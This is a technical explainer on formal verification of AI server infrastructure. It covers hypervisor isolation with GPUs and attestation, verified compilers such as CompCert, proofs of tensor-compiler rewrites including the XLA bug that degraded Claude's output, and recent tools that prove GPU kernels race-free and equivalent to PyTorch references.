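Google's protected KVM, or pKVM, applies the same idea to Android phones. A small hypervisor runs with more privileges than Android's Linux kernel and can stop that kernel from accessing a protected virtual machine's memory. Secrets in that machine should therefore stay safe even if an attacker compromises Android. pKVM is widely used, but no proof covers all of it. Researchers have verified individual parts, including a memory allocator, and written an executable specification that testers can check the hypervisor's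 behaviour against.

### What changes when a GPU is attached

The page tables described above restrict code on the main processor but not a GPU's direct memory access. The IOMMU, which Arm calls the System Memory Management Unit (SMMU), restricts that access. As Linaro explains, each request from a device carries a number that identifies its source, which the SMMU uses to select the translations that apply.

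If a cloud provider assigns a GPU to Alice's virtual machine, the hypervisor can give the GPU tables that map only Alice's memory. Her driver can then send work directly to the GPU without involving the hypervisor in every transfer, so a verified hypervisor need not slow down the GPU's calculations. But isolation now depends on both these tables and the CPU's page tables, and a proof has to show that the two sets are always consistent about who owns each page.

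To take a page back from Alice, the hypervisor has to remove it from both sets of tables and wait until the SMMU has discarded any stored copy of the old translation. It can safely erase the page and give it to Bob only after that. If it didn't wait, Alice's GPU could still write to memory that now belonged to Bob. SeKVM's core manages the SMMU's tables as well as the processor's. AWS's engine also controls access to devices, but its proofs do not yet cover PCI device management.

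A GPU also has its own memory, which the hypervisor doesn't clear when it erases main memory. Something has to wipe that memory before the next customer uses the GPU, and check that the previous customer hasn't altered the GPU's firmware. In large AI servers, GPUs exchange data over direct links that bypass the main processor's IOMMU. A complete proof of isolation would have to include these links or assume they are set up correctly.

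The largest GPU instances usually occupy a whole server, so two tenants may never use the same server at the same time. For customers of these instances, data left behind by earlier users and access by the provider's staff are probably larger concerns than attacks from another tenant. The GPUBreach attack also showed that a GPU driver can be unsafe even when the IOMMU works correctly.

### Confidential computing and attestation

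Confidential computing tries to protect a virtual machine even from its hypervisor. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor cannot read, or blocks the hypervisor's access in hardware. The customer no longer has to trust the provider's hypervisor to keep data secret, but must trust the chip, its firmware and its manufacturer. With AWS's engine, the customer instead trusts a small piece of the provider's software, and the proof is a reason to do so.

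A GPU complicates this scheme because it normally cannot read the protected memory. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the confidential computing that NVIDIA offers on those GPUs. On Hopper, the driver encrypts data and places it in a shared buffer, from which the GPU copies the data and decrypts it internally. The extra work slows transfers between the processor and the GPU but has much less effect on calculations that stay within the GPU.

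Newer designs allow a virtual machine to check a device and then let it access the protected memory. AMD (2023) describes one such design, SEV-TIO, but cautions that its descriptions are goals and that products may fall short of them. Arm's version adds a table that controls access to each block of physical memory, and both the processors and the SMMU check it. According to Linaro, the first Linux code for assigning devices under this scheme was posted for comment only in July 2025.

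Confidential computing also depends on trusted software, which engineers can verify. *ACE* (2025), a design for embedded RISC-V processors, removes the hypervisor from the trusted computing base and includes a proof of memory safety for a core part of the implementation. That proof is a useful start, but it is far weaker than a proof that no data can leak.

Customers also need to know which software a remote server is running. Attestation provides a signed statement about this:

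1. As the machine starts, it records a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, of each important piece of software.
2. A security chip or processor signs the hashes with a key that never leaves the hardware.
3. The customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with the expected values.
4. If they match, the customer releases a secret, such as the key that decrypts a model's weights.

A customer who wants assurance from a verified hypervisor needs attestation as well as a proof, because the proof applies to particular source code and cannot show what a server has loaded. Attestation can identify the loaded program but cannot show that it is correct. AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* explains how customers can prove to a third party that a virtual machine gives its own administrators no access to the data inside. This attestation covers the software in the customer's machine,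 so the customer still depends on AWS to identify the engine underneath it.

A customer using a GPU has to check attestation reports from both the processor and the GPU, and confirm that they describe the same server. Otherwise an attacker could pair a genuine report from one GPU with a different, compromised GPU. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of CC* examines whether trust can extend across the processor and the GPU when Intel's confidential virtual machines use NVIDIA H100 GPUs on Google Cloud. Baker and colleagues want much stronger foundations before states rely on these features to check each other's AI development. They call for carefully vetted, open-source hardware designs for secure boot and confidential computing, and for leading AI chips to adopt them.

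### Whether any accelerator runs on a verified hypervisor

As of early December 2026, no accelerator instance appears to run on a verified hypervisor. AWS has confirmed its verified Nitro Isolation Engine only for Graviton5 instances, which are general-purpose machines. AWS added more Graviton5 instances in December. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) describes versions for networking, storage and databases, none with a GPU.

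AWS's newest GPU instances, the P7 series, became available on December 1. Buck (2026), in *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2*, says they use NVIDIA's Vera Rubin platform, whose full systems pair Rubin GPUs with NVIDIA's own Vera processors. When AWS's chief executive presented the instances, he credited Nitro with "enhanced security", according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, but did not mention the Isolation Engine.

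The Nitro Isolation Engine is easy to confuse with the wider Nitro System because they share a name. AWS said in a blog post quoted by AWSInsider (2024) that its employees have no mechanism for accessing customer data on any Nitro-based instance, including those with GPUs. This claim concerns the design of the whole Nitro System, and the Isabelle proofs support it only where the engine runs.

AI companies can already use the engine for work on ordinary processors, such as running code that AI agents have written. Meta has agreed to deploy tens of millions of Graviton5 cores for its AI agents, according to InfoQ's *AWS Graviton5 Reaches General Availability with 192 Cores*.

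Trainium, AWS's own AI chip, is the accelerator most likely to be used with the engine first. AWS says Trainium systems use Graviton as the host processor but doesn't specify the generation. If a Trainium server used Graviton5 and ran the engine, the existing proofs would help protect the virtual machine's main memory and registers, but would not yet show that the engine had attached the Trainium chips safely.

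## Verified compilers and the compilers that machine learning uses

A compiler translates source code into processor instructions, and a mistake in the translation can make a program misbehave even if its source code has been proved correct. An AI server relies on ordinary compilers such as GCC and LLVM's Clang for its operating system and libraries. It also relies on tensor compilers, which turn a model into GPU kernels or code for other AI chips. A verified C compiler has been publicly available since 2008. There is no comparable tensor compiler yet, only proofs about some parts of tensor compilers.

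### CompCert's theorem

CompCert compiles nearly all of standard C for Arm, x86, PowerPC and RISC-V processors. Its developers wrote most of it in Coq's own programming language, so they could prove theorems about the compiler in the tool they used to write it. The first version took 42,000 lines of Coq and about three person-years, according to Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, and 76% of those lines were proof. The main theorem has this form:

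```
if    the source program S can never go wrong
and   the compiler turns S into C without reporting an error
then  every behaviour of C is also a behaviour of S
```

A program's behaviour here means its input and output, and whether it finishes, crashes or runs forever. It does not include running time or memory use. Some cryptographic routines are written to take the same time for every key, so that attackers can't learn the key from the timing. The compiler could remove this protection without contradicting the theorem.

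The theorem holds in only one direction because C gives compilers some freedom. For example, C often lets the compiler choose which of two function calls in an expression to make first, so the source program has two permitted behaviours and the output has only one.

"Going wrong" means undefined behaviour, such as reading past the end of an array, for which the C standard sets no requirements. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, count 191 kinds and describe a case from Native Client, Google's sandbox for untrusted code. After a routine clean-up, the source shifted a 32-bit number by 32 places, which is undefined, and the compiler turned a safety check into an instruction that did nothing. CompCert's theorem would not exclude this, because its first condition fails. The theorem is most valuable for source code that already has its own proof.

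### How the proof fits together

CompCert works in 15 passes, each making one kind of change. If pass 1 preserves behaviour from S to an intermediate program I, and pass 2 preserves it from I to C, then together they preserve it from S to C. The developers could therefore prove each pass correct separately and combine the proofs.

Register allocation, the pass that assigns a program's variables to the processor's few registers, is a good example. Suppose that *a* starts in register r1 and *b* in r2:

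```
source               compiled code
t := a + b           r1 := r1 + r2
u := t * 4           r1 := r1 * 4
return u             return r1
```

If *a* is 3 and *b* is 5, r1 holds 8 after the first line, while the source variable *a* is still 3. This mismatch is harmless because the program never reads *a* again. The proof therefore uses a relation that ignores such dead variables. It requires that, at every point, each variable the program may still read has the same value as its assigned register or memory slot. The developers then use what computer scientists call a simulation proof. As in seL4's refinement proof, they show that matching steps preserve the relation, here with the same input and output on both sides.

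seL4's proof starts from a step of the concrete program, whereas a CompCert simulation starts from a step of the source. Leroy chose this direction because the proof can then follow the source program's execution. It is sufficient because the languages in his proof are deterministic: each program has only one behaviour for given inputs, so if the output reproduces the source's behaviour, it cannot have any others.

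Choosing registers well is a hard search problem, and the search algorithm is awkward to verify. Leroy left the algorithm unverified and used a small verified checker, which examines each proposed assignment and stops compilation if two variables needed at the same time share a register.

### CompCert's faults and the Csmith study

The proof covers compilation from parsed and simplified C to a structured form of assembly code. CompCert's manual estimates that about 10% of the compiler's algorithms remain unverified, including some early simplifications, assembling and linking. Relying on the theorem also means trusting its definitions of C and of each processor's assembly language, as well as Coq and the software that turns Coq code into a runnable program. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, cite an average of one critical bug a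 year in Coq. They think it very unlikely that CompCert's developers could accidentally exploit such a bug without review or testing catching it.

Yang and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether the proof made a difference. Their tool, Csmith, generated random C programs without undefined behaviour. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one output differed from the rest, the compiler used for it was probably wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and GCC's developers gave 25 of them the priority that blocks a release. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and silently produced wrong code for another. For instance, a version of GCC shipped with Ubuntu Linux compiled a comparison of 1 with 255 so that 1 came out larger.

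Csmith also found wrong-code bugs in CompCert, in the parts without proofs, but it found none of the optimisation errors that it had found in all the other compilers. By early 2011, about six CPU-years of testing had found no further wrong-code errors in CompCert's development version. These results are strong evidence for the proof, although Csmith did not generate floating-point arithmetic, the kind that matters most for machine learning.

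The figures for GCC and LLVM are 15 years old and don't describe either compiler today. CompCert's more recent faults follow a similar pattern. The release notes for the February 2026 version, reproduced in NewReleases' *github AbsInt/CompCert v3.17*, list errors in translating switch statements, before the verified passes begin, and in evaluating constants. They also list Arm instructions with addressing modes that the processor doesn't support, probably because the model of Arm assembly differs from the real instruction set.

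CakeML compiles a dialect of ML, a functional programming language unrelated to machine learning. Its proof, in the proof assistant HOL4, extends further down than CompCert's and covers compilation from source text to the bytes of machine code. The developers also ran the compiler on its own source inside HOL4, so they don't have to trust a separate compiler to build it, whereas CompCert's users must. But few programmers write in ML, while C is used throughout an AI server's software.

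### What a verified C compiler costs in speed

On a 64-bit Arm processor, code compiled by CompCert runs about 10% slower than code compiled by GCC 11 at GCC's first optimisation level, and about twice as fast as unoptimised GCC code. In an older comparison by CompCert's developers, with GCC 4 on an IBM processor, CompCert's code was 15% slower than GCC's at the second level and 20% slower at the third. The slowdown is greater for matrix calculations because CompCert does not optimise loops.

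CompCert cannot generate code for GPUs, which do most of the matrix calculations in an AI server. A bigger obstacle is that its guarantee applies only to whole programs that it compiled, so it would have to compile all 244 of vLLM's dynamic libraries and the Python interpreter. CompCert is a better fit for small, critical programs written in C. The aviation industry already uses it this way. In March 2026, CompCert's developers announced its qualification for a computer in ATR 42 and 72 aircraft, the first time that using a compiler had earned credit towards certifying critical avionics software.

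### Checking each translation

Developers change GCC, LLVM and tensor compilers constantly, and a proof like CompCert's needs repair whenever a verified algorithm changes. Translation validation, which seL4's developers use for their binary, avoids these repairs by checking each output of a compiler against its input. The checker depends on the semantics of the source and target languages, which change much less often than the compiler's optimisations. Leroy shows that if the checker is proved correct, the guarantee is as strong as that of a verified compiler. CompCert uses such a checker for register allocation.

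Alive2 applies the idea to LLVM's intermediate language, the form in which LLVM optimises programs. It takes a function before and after an optimisation and asks an SMT solver for an input on which the new version does something that the old one did not allow. Consider this change on signed 8-bit integers:

```
before:   (x * 2) / 2
after:    x
```

For x = 100, the product 200 does not fit and wraps to −56, so the original returns −28 and the replacement returns 100. The solver would report such an x as a counterexample. LLVM can also mark a multiplication as guaranteed not to overflow. The replacement is then correct, because the original has no defined result for x = 100.

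Alive2 requires no changes to LLVM, and its developers have used it to find dozens of bugs. Its guarantee is weaker than CompCert's. Alive2 unrolls loops only a limited number of times, so it can miss an error that appears in a later iteration, and the solver sometimes times out. It also does not check the generated machine code.

Validation could lose some of its advantage if proofs take less work to write. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* reports that in early 2026 an AI model wrote a 7,800-line proof for one pass of CertiRocq, another verified compiler, in about four days.

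### Rewriting a model's computation

XLA, which began at Google, compiles models written in JAX, TensorFlow or PyTorch and is the main compiler for Google's TPU chips. TVM is an open-source compiler that searches for fast ways to run a model on many kinds of hardware. Triton is a Python-like language for GPU kernels, and torch.compile generates Triton code for GPUs. MLIR, part of the LLVM project, is a toolkit for building such compilers, including Triton's. None of them appears to have a correctness proof that covers every step from model to machine code.

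Researchers have made the most progress with tensor-graph rewrites. A tensor is an array with any number of axes: a vector has one axis and a matrix has two. The compiler represents a model as a graph of operations on tensors, and a rewrite replaces part of the graph with something faster that should give the same result. *Automatically Generating ML Compiler Backends from Tensor Accelerator ISA Descriptions* (2025) gives a simple example from XLA, in which one slice of a tensor replaces a slice of a slice:

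```
slice[s1:e1]( slice[s2:e2](x) )   →   slice[s1+s2 : e1+s2](x)
```

If the inner slice takes positions 2 to 8 of a vector and the outer slice takes positions 1 to 3 of that result, the final elements come from positions 3 to 5 of the original vector, and the rewritten version reads them directly.

Other rules are much less obvious, and a rule can be correct for vectors but wrong for matrices. Arora, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *TensorRight*, construct one such case. The left side of their rule keeps the first half of every axis, and the right side keeps every second position. Both sides then set to zero every element whose indices are all at least 1. For a vector with four elements, only the first element survives on either side, so the results agree. For a 4 × 4 matrix they differ:

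```
left side          right side
y00   y01          y00   y02
y10    0           y20    0
```

TensorRight proves rules for any number of axes of any size. An SMT solver can handle unlimited sizes, but it cannot check infinitely many numbers of axes one by one. Arora and colleagues therefore proved that each rule has a number k such that checking up to k axes is enough. Suppose a rule fails at some element of a tensor with k + 1 axes. The failure depends on a few conditions, such as whether the element lies in the padding, and preserving each condition's outcome requires keeping at most one particular axis. If at most k axes must be kept, removing one of the others still leaves a failure. A rule that holds for k axes therefore holds for k + 1, and for every larger number. For a rule with one input tensor and one group of axes, k is at most m + n(n − 1)/2 (or 1, if that is larger), where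 m is the number of conditions and n is the number of different places where the rule reads the tensor.

The team applied this to all 175 rules in XLA's algebraic simplifier:

| Kind of rule | Rules in XLA | Proved by TensorRight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple arithmetic on each element | 56 | 45 |
| Advanced arithmetic, such as powers | 10 | 1 |
| Sums and other reductions | 22 | 17 |
| Changes to a tensor's layout | 29 | 0 |
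| Others, such as slices and padding | 58 | 52 |
| Total | 175 | 115 |

TensorRight needed less than a second for 108 of the 115 proofs. It also proved a general version of a rule that XLA's engineers had deliberately kept narrow. The rule merges padding into a convolution, an operation that slides a small filter over its input. In a code comment, the engineers wrote of one combination that "we cowardly refuse to think about it". That case is difficult because a convolution can first spread out its input. If it inserts one zero after each element, three elements of padding take up six positions, so the general rule has to multiply the padding by two.

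These proofs cover the rules as the researchers restated them in TensorRight's language, but not the C++ code that applies the rules in XLA or later stages such as generating machine code. *Automatically Generating ML Compiler Backends from Tensor Accelerator ISA Descriptions* takes XLA's whole rule set as axioms, so its notion of a correct translation also depends on rules that nobody has proved. Another project, ATL, can handle layout changes, but its users must write proofs by hand in Coq.

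### Why floating-point arithmetic breaks the rules

TensorRight treats a tensor's elements as Booleans, integers or real numbers. Models use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, and the order of operations can change the answer. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. Near 100 million, this leaves a gap of 8 between neighbouring numbers, so 100,000,001 rounds to 100,000,000:

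```
(1e8 + 1) - 1e8   =   1e8 - 1e8   =   0
(1e8 - 1e8) + 1   =   0 + 1       =   1
```

The two lines are equal in ordinary algebra, and a proof about real numbers would allow a compiler to replace either with the other. The error grows at lower precision. In bf16, a 16-bit format common in AI models, 256 + 1 rounds to 256.

C compilers normally keep arithmetic in the order the programmer wrote it, and CompCert's proof has covered floating-point arithmetic since 2012. A tensor compiler has good reason to change the order, because a chip can add thousands of numbers much faster if it sums many groups in parallel and then combines the totals. TensorRight proves many rules about sums by showing that both sides of each rule add up the same collection of values, which ignores the order of addition.

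An exact match is therefore too strict a specification for most tensor compilers. The natural alternative is to bound the error, but a useful bound is hard to choose. Returning 0 instead of 1 is a tiny error compared with inputs of 100 million, but it could cause a serious failure if the next operation divides by the result. Most rounding differences in a model are harmless, but they matter when the program has to make a discrete choice, such as which token comes next.

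### The XLA fault that reached Claude's users

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. One involved such a choice in XLA on TPUs. The other two were a routing error and a server misconfiguration, so a perfect compiler would have prevented only part of the degradation.

To produce a token, Claude computes a probability for every candidate and then chooses among the most likely ones. The model computed these probabilities in bf16, but the TPU's vector units work natively in 32 bits, and a default setting let the XLA compiler run some operations in 32 bits. Different operations could then identify different tokens as the most probable. For example, a top score of 2.003 in 32 bits rounds to 2.0 in bf16. If a program computed a cut-off from the 32-bit score and compared the rounded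 score with it, the program would discard the best token for falling below the cut-off.

Anthropic's engineers had added a workaround in December 2024 after seeing tokens disappear. In late August 2025 they rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a different bug. To save time, the code used an approximate "top-k" operation, which finds the k highest-scoring tokens but may make mistakes near the bottom of the list. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the compiled version returned completely wrong results and could drop the highest-scoring token.

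The fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 until a rollback on September 4, and it probably affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It was hard to reproduce because it depended on which operations ran nearby and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic's benchmarks did not detect it, partly because Claude often recovers from a single bad token. The engineers switched to an exact top-k operation and did more of the calculation in 32-bit precision.

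TensorRight's proofs would not have caught this fault, since they ignore precision and don't cover the machine code for top-k. Translation validation might have caught it, but only with the right specification. The compiler setting permitted extra precision, so a validator that accepted the setting would also have accepted the mismatch. A better specification would require that every operation use the same rounded scores and that the list always contain the highest-scoring token. Proving this for the compiled code would have ruled out the bug, but would have required a formal model of the TPU's instructions.

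Differential testing, the method behind Csmith, would probably have found the bug with far less effort. Engineers could have run the approximate and exact operations on the same random scores, across many batch sizes and configurations, and flagged every case where the top token was missing. They would have had to test the complete compiled program, because the bug depended on the surrounding code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the software engineer Mike Hearn, who noticed that Anthropic's published test for the bug printed its outputs but did not check them automatically.

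A permanent check in the serving code could have caught any cases that the tests missed. Finding the token with the highest score is much easier than sorting the top k, so the server could confirm at each step that this token was in the list and fall back to the exact operation if it wasn't. CompCert similarly runs a simple check on the result of its register allocator's complicated search.

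## Proving GPU kernels correct

The proofs about tensor compilers do not cover the code that a GPU runs. Another approach is to check each finished GPU kernel, whether a compiler, an engineer or an AI agent wrote it. Older tools could usually show only that a kernel's threads do not interfere with one another. Since late 2025, several groups have also proved that optimised kernels compute the right result, though they have nearly always ignored rounding.

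### Threads, warps and barriers

A GPU kernel runs the same code in thousands of threads, and each thread uses its own number to select its data. NVIDIA's chips group threads into warps of 32, and several warps form a block of up to 1,024 threads. Every block can access the GPU's main memory and also has its own shared memory, which is fast but holds at most a few hundred kilobytes. Threads typically load part of a matrix into shared memory, calculate with it and write the result back to main memory.

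Threads can progress at different rates, even within a warp, so the programmer has to add barriers to synchronize them. A thread that reaches a block-wide barrier waits until every other thread in the block has arrived or finished. Unnecessary barriers slow the kernel down, but a missing one can cause a data race, in which two threads access the same location, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing determines which access happens first.

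### A parallel sum with a missing barrier

Four threads, numbered t = 0 to 3, can add four numbers in two rounds, using an array called buf in shared memory:

```
buf[t] := x[t]
barrier
if t < 2:   buf[t] := buf[t] + buf[t+2]
if t < 1:   buf[t] := buf[t] + buf[t+1]
```

For the inputs 3, 1, 4 and 2, thread 0 computes 3 + 4 = 7 while thread 1 computes 1 + 2 = 3. Thread 0 then adds the two results and gets 10. But nothing makes thread 0 wait for thread 1, so thread 0 may read the old value 1 from buf[1] and return 8.

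The conflicting accesses are thread 1's write to buf[1] in the third line and thread 0's read of buf[1] in the fourth. To find them, a verifier can divide the code into phases at the barriers and check a condition for every phase and every two different threads i and j:

```
writes(i) ∩ writes(j) = ∅    and    writes(i) ∩ reads(j) = ∅
```

The last two lines form a single phase. In it, thread 1 writes buf[1] and thread 0 reads buf[0], buf[1] and buf[2], so the second part of the condition fails. Another barrier corrects the program:

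```
buf[t] := x[t]
barrier
if t < 2:   buf[t] := buf[t] + buf[t+2]
barrier
if t < 1:   buf[t] := buf[t] + buf[t+1]
```

In the middle phase, thread 0 now uses only positions 0 and 2, and thread 1 uses only positions 1 and 3. In the last phase, only thread 0 accesses the array.

Even a well-known NVIDIA tutorial on parallel sums left out such barriers in its three fastest versions, because the threads of a warp ran in step at the time, a guarantee NVIDIA later withdrew. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey et al., 2026) presents a checker called Volta that rejects all three versions and proves the four slower ones correct.

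### From memory bounds to equivalence

The easiest property to prove is usually that a kernel never reads or writes outside its arrays, because the proof needs only the arrays' sizes and the addresses each thread computes. Tests can miss even out-of-bounds accesses. Driscoll and colleagues ran a kernel in which 64 threads read from an array of 48 elements. On three generations of NVIDIA GPUs, the extra threads read zeros without crashing, and NVIDIA's checking tool reported no error.

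Data races are harder to exclude, because a proof has to compare the threads and account for the barriers. The proof must also rule out barrier divergence, in which some threads of a block reach a barrier that others skip. If a programmer put the second barrier above inside the "if t < 2" branch, threads 2 and 3 would skip it. CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system, forbids this, and the kernel may hang. A verifier therefore has to show that all threads of a block make the same choice at any branch that contains a block-wide barrier.

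Equivalence to a reference is the hardest property to prove, because the kernel must produce the same output as a simpler trusted program, often a few lines of PyTorch, for every permitted input. A proof of equivalence doesn't always establish the easier properties. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) proves equivalence in a model with unlimited memory, so a kernel could satisfy the theorem by computing the right matrix and still write past the end of the memory the host program allocated.

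### Two arbitrary threads

A block of 1,024 threads contains more than half a million pairs. GPUVerify, a tool from 2012, avoids checking each pair by reasoning about two threads whose numbers i and j are unknown. This is enough because any race involves just two threads, and it is no harder for a thousand threads than for four. In the faulty sum, thread i writes buf[i] if i < 2, and thread j reads buf[j+1] if j < 1. An SMT solver can look for different i and j that make these locations the same, and it would find i = 1 and j = 0.

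The drawback is that the verifier no longer tracks what the other threads wrote. It has to assume that shared memory could hold almost anything, which can cause false alarms if a kernel reads an address from there. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) explains that GPUVerify checks for races and barrier divergence, not for the right result. Driscoll and colleagues add that several analyses are sound only if every barrier covers a whole block. Many AI kernels break this condition because they use tensor cores, the GPU's matrix-multiplication units, which can synchronise a single warp.

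### Running a kernel on symbols

Volta checks kernels in PTX, the lowest-level language that NVIDIA documents for its GPUs. It runs the kernel on symbols instead of numbers. Each thread runs until it reaches a barrier, and Volta records every address the thread uses and reports any race. Volta tries only one order of threads, which is enough because Driscoll and colleagues proved that if one order shows no race or deadlock, every order gives the same result. The central step of their proof was checked in the proof assistant Agda.

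For the corrected sum, Volta would produce the expression (x₀ + x₂) + (x₁ + x₃), while a simple reference might give ((x₀ + x₁) + x₂) + x₃. Volta treats the inputs as real numbers, so it accepts the two expressions as equal, although floating-point arithmetic could give slightly different answers.

Attention, the operation that lets a language model relate tokens to one another, is harder to verify because it contains exponentials. A simple kernel divides e^xᵢ by the sum of e^xⱼ over all j. Fast kernels subtract the largest input, M, from every exponent to avoid huge numbers. The factor e^−M cancels, so the results are equal, but fast kernels update M as they read the inputs, which makes the expressions long. Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver, could not verify three such kernels.

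Volta handles exponentials with a theorem about sums of the form p₁e^h₁ + p₂e^h₂ + …, where the p's and h's are polynomials and the h's differ by more than a constant. Such a sum is zero for every input only if all the p's are zero, because the fastest-growing exponential eventually outgrows the other terms, so they can't cancel it. Volta can therefore subtract one kernel's expression from the other's, collect the terms and check that nothing remains.

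Volta also proved the correctness of an AI-written convolution kernel that ran about 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch's version. But it works only if all array sizes are known in advance and the kernel's branches and addresses don't depend on the data. This excludes top-k, the operation behind the XLA fault that affected Claude. Volta compares only the first block of each kernel and assumes that the others behave the same way.

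### Annotations written by AI models

VerCors, an older verifier for parallel programs, can prove a kernel safe for many array sizes at once by tracking permissions. A thread needs the whole permission for a memory location to write to it, and any fraction of that permission to read it. The fractions held for a location can never add up to more than one, so no thread can write to it while another is using it. In the corrected sum, thread 1 would hold the whole permission for buf[1] during the first addition and pass it to thread 0 at the second barrier.

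VerCors needs annotations that describe how the threads divide and exchange permissions. *ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) uses an AI model to write them. If the model writes a wrong annotation, VerCors normally rejects it and the model tries again. The KernelBench benchmark asks AI models to write GPU kernels for given PyTorch programs. At level 1, which consists mainly of single operations, ProofWright proved memory safety and the absence of races for 74 of the 100 kernels.

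In 17 of the other cases, the solver behaved erratically even though the annotations looked reasonable. The AI model failed in the remaining 9, for instance where a kernel used one array's contents as indices into another. The model's success depended heavily on a guide it had compiled from earlier proofs. It verified only 13 kernels when it had worked examples but no guide, and none when it had neither.

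Chatterjee and colleagues also describe an AI-written kernel that passed repeated tests even though it had a data race. The kernel processed numbers in groups of four, and when the length was not a multiple of four, several blocks wrote to the same leftover elements.

ProofWright proved equivalence for only 14 kernels, all simple ones in which each thread computes one output. Even these results depended partly on researchers checking by hand that an AI model had correctly translated the mathematical specification into annotations. VerCors also did not support tensor-core instructions, which the fastest matrix kernels use.

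Browne and colleagues replaced the AI translation with a fixed program that converts both the PyTorch reference and the CUDA kernel into Lean. They used VerCors to prove safety and Lean to prove equivalence. With Claude Opus 5, their system proved equivalence for all 30 problems they chose, safety for 23, and both for 22. The Lean proofs concern a sequential version of each kernel, so they depend on the translator being correct and on VerCors' proof that the threads do not interfere.

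Verifying the kernels with 32-bit floating-point arithmetic exposed errors that a proof about real numbers would miss. One kernel returned −0 where the reference returned +0. Another used a maximum function that silently discards NaN, the value that marks an invalid result, while the reference passes it on.

This precision makes the theorem stricter than many engineers want. In the matrix problems, the order of addition is part of the specification. The corrected parallel sum would fail against a reference that adds its inputs from left to right, although most engineers would accept either answer. Browne and colleagues also treat functions such as the exponential as unknown but identical in the reference and the kernel, so their theorem applies only if both use the same implementation.

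### Kernels for recent chips

Recent NVIDIA GPUs have separate units that copy data and multiply matrices while the threads continue with other work. The fastest kernels use these units through warp specialisation, in which one warp starts the copies and another starts the multiplications. The second warp waits for its data at a barrier that counts both arriving threads and outstanding bytes.

The byte count can rise as well as fall, which creates a new kind of error. Suppose a kernel needs two blocks of data and adds each copy's bytes to the count separately. If the first copy finishes before the kernel adds the second copy's bytes, the count reaches zero too early. The barrier then opens, and the multiplication may begin before the second block has arrived.

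*SentryWard* (Wu, Vennam et al., 2026) presents a tool that can exclude such errors. The tool simulates one execution, builds a graph of which events must come before others, and checks that every other possible execution would open the barriers at the same points. It then looks for unordered accesses to the same memory and compares the output with a PyTorch reference.

SentryWard verified 105 of 189 kernel configurations from 12 widely used libraries and compilers, including PyTorch, vLLM and FlashAttention, and flagged 64 for possible faults. It did not support another 17 because their control flow depended on the data. Some of the flagged faults are harmless in practice. For one kernel from NVIDIA's CUTLASS library, for example, a recent version of the compiler already inserts the missing wait.

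Others are real errors. A kernel in FlashMLA, an attention library, passed all 1,534 of its tests. When the researchers added a short delay before one group of threads read a shared buffer, it gave wrong results in 637 of them. After they added a barrier, all the tests passed even with the delay. Developers have also fixed faults that SentryWard found in CUTLASS, FlashInfer and vLLM. These cases are strong evidence that ordinary tests miss races in production kernels.

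These proofs don't slow a kernel down, and they can make it faster by showing which barriers are unnecessary. Wu and colleagues removed synchronisation from 83 kernels in this way. The median gain was only 1%, but one kernel's running time fell by 15%.

LARK is more general and much more expensive. Human experts check a Lean model of the GPU and its instructions once for each language, and LARK supports CUDA, PTX and AMD's HIP. For each kernel, LARK first proves that there are no races. An AI agent then divides the kernel into segments, Lean checks the division, and agents prove that the segments together compute what the PyTorch program specifies. LARK rejected all 42 kernels that the researchers had deliberately broken.

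LARK also verified nine of ten kernels taken from open-source libraries, after the researchers adapted the kernels. Most of the changes did not affect what a kernel computes, but nine of the ten kernels had at least one that did, such as reading a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one. The theorems therefore apply to close variants of the code that people run. LARK rejected the tenth kernel for a previously unknown race, which was harmless because the kernel discarded the affected value.

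The benchmarks are too different for a ranking, but the table shows what each project achieved.

| Project | Benchmark | Proved | Time or cost | Arithmetic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volta | 26 comparisons, including matrix multiplication and attention | 26 | Under 3 minutes each | Real numbers |
| ProofWright | 100 KernelBench level-1 problems | 74 safe, 14 also equivalent | About 3 minutes each | Integers or real numbers |
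| Browne and colleagues | 30 KernelBench problems | 22 with Claude Opus 5, 11 with GPT-5.6 Terra | 9 and 14 hours in total | 32-bit floating point |
| SentryWard | 189 library configurations | 105 | Median of 14.9 seconds | Real numbers |
| LARK, with GLM 5.3 | 12 single operations in PTX | 10 | 315 million input tokens per proof | Real numbers |
| LARK, with Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 combined operations in PTX | 5 | 107 million input tokens per proof | Real numbers |

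### Models of PTX and languages for safer kernels

A proof about PTX code is only as reliable as its model of PTX. Zhang and colleagues tested their definition of each instruction on real GPUs with random inputs. *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (2026) presents another model, with 2,629 lines of definitions. Its proofs cover nine kernel entry points with 454 instructions in total and take 34,034 lines, or about 75 lines per instruction. Wu and colleagues also cite TxVerify, a project that uses AI agents to help write Lean proofs about PTX kernels. TxVerify separates a shared core of PTX semantics from the assumptions that each kernel needs. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* lists a plan by the start-up SF-Tensor to formalise PTX in Lean.

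Small details of the model can change whether a kernel is accepted. In a kernel from the FlashInfer library, the threads of a warp exchanged values directly and then reused a location in shared memory. The exchange makes the threads wait for one another, but PTX does not guarantee that it also orders their memory accesses. SentryWard therefore reported a race, whereas a model that treated the exchange as a full barrier would have accepted the kernel.

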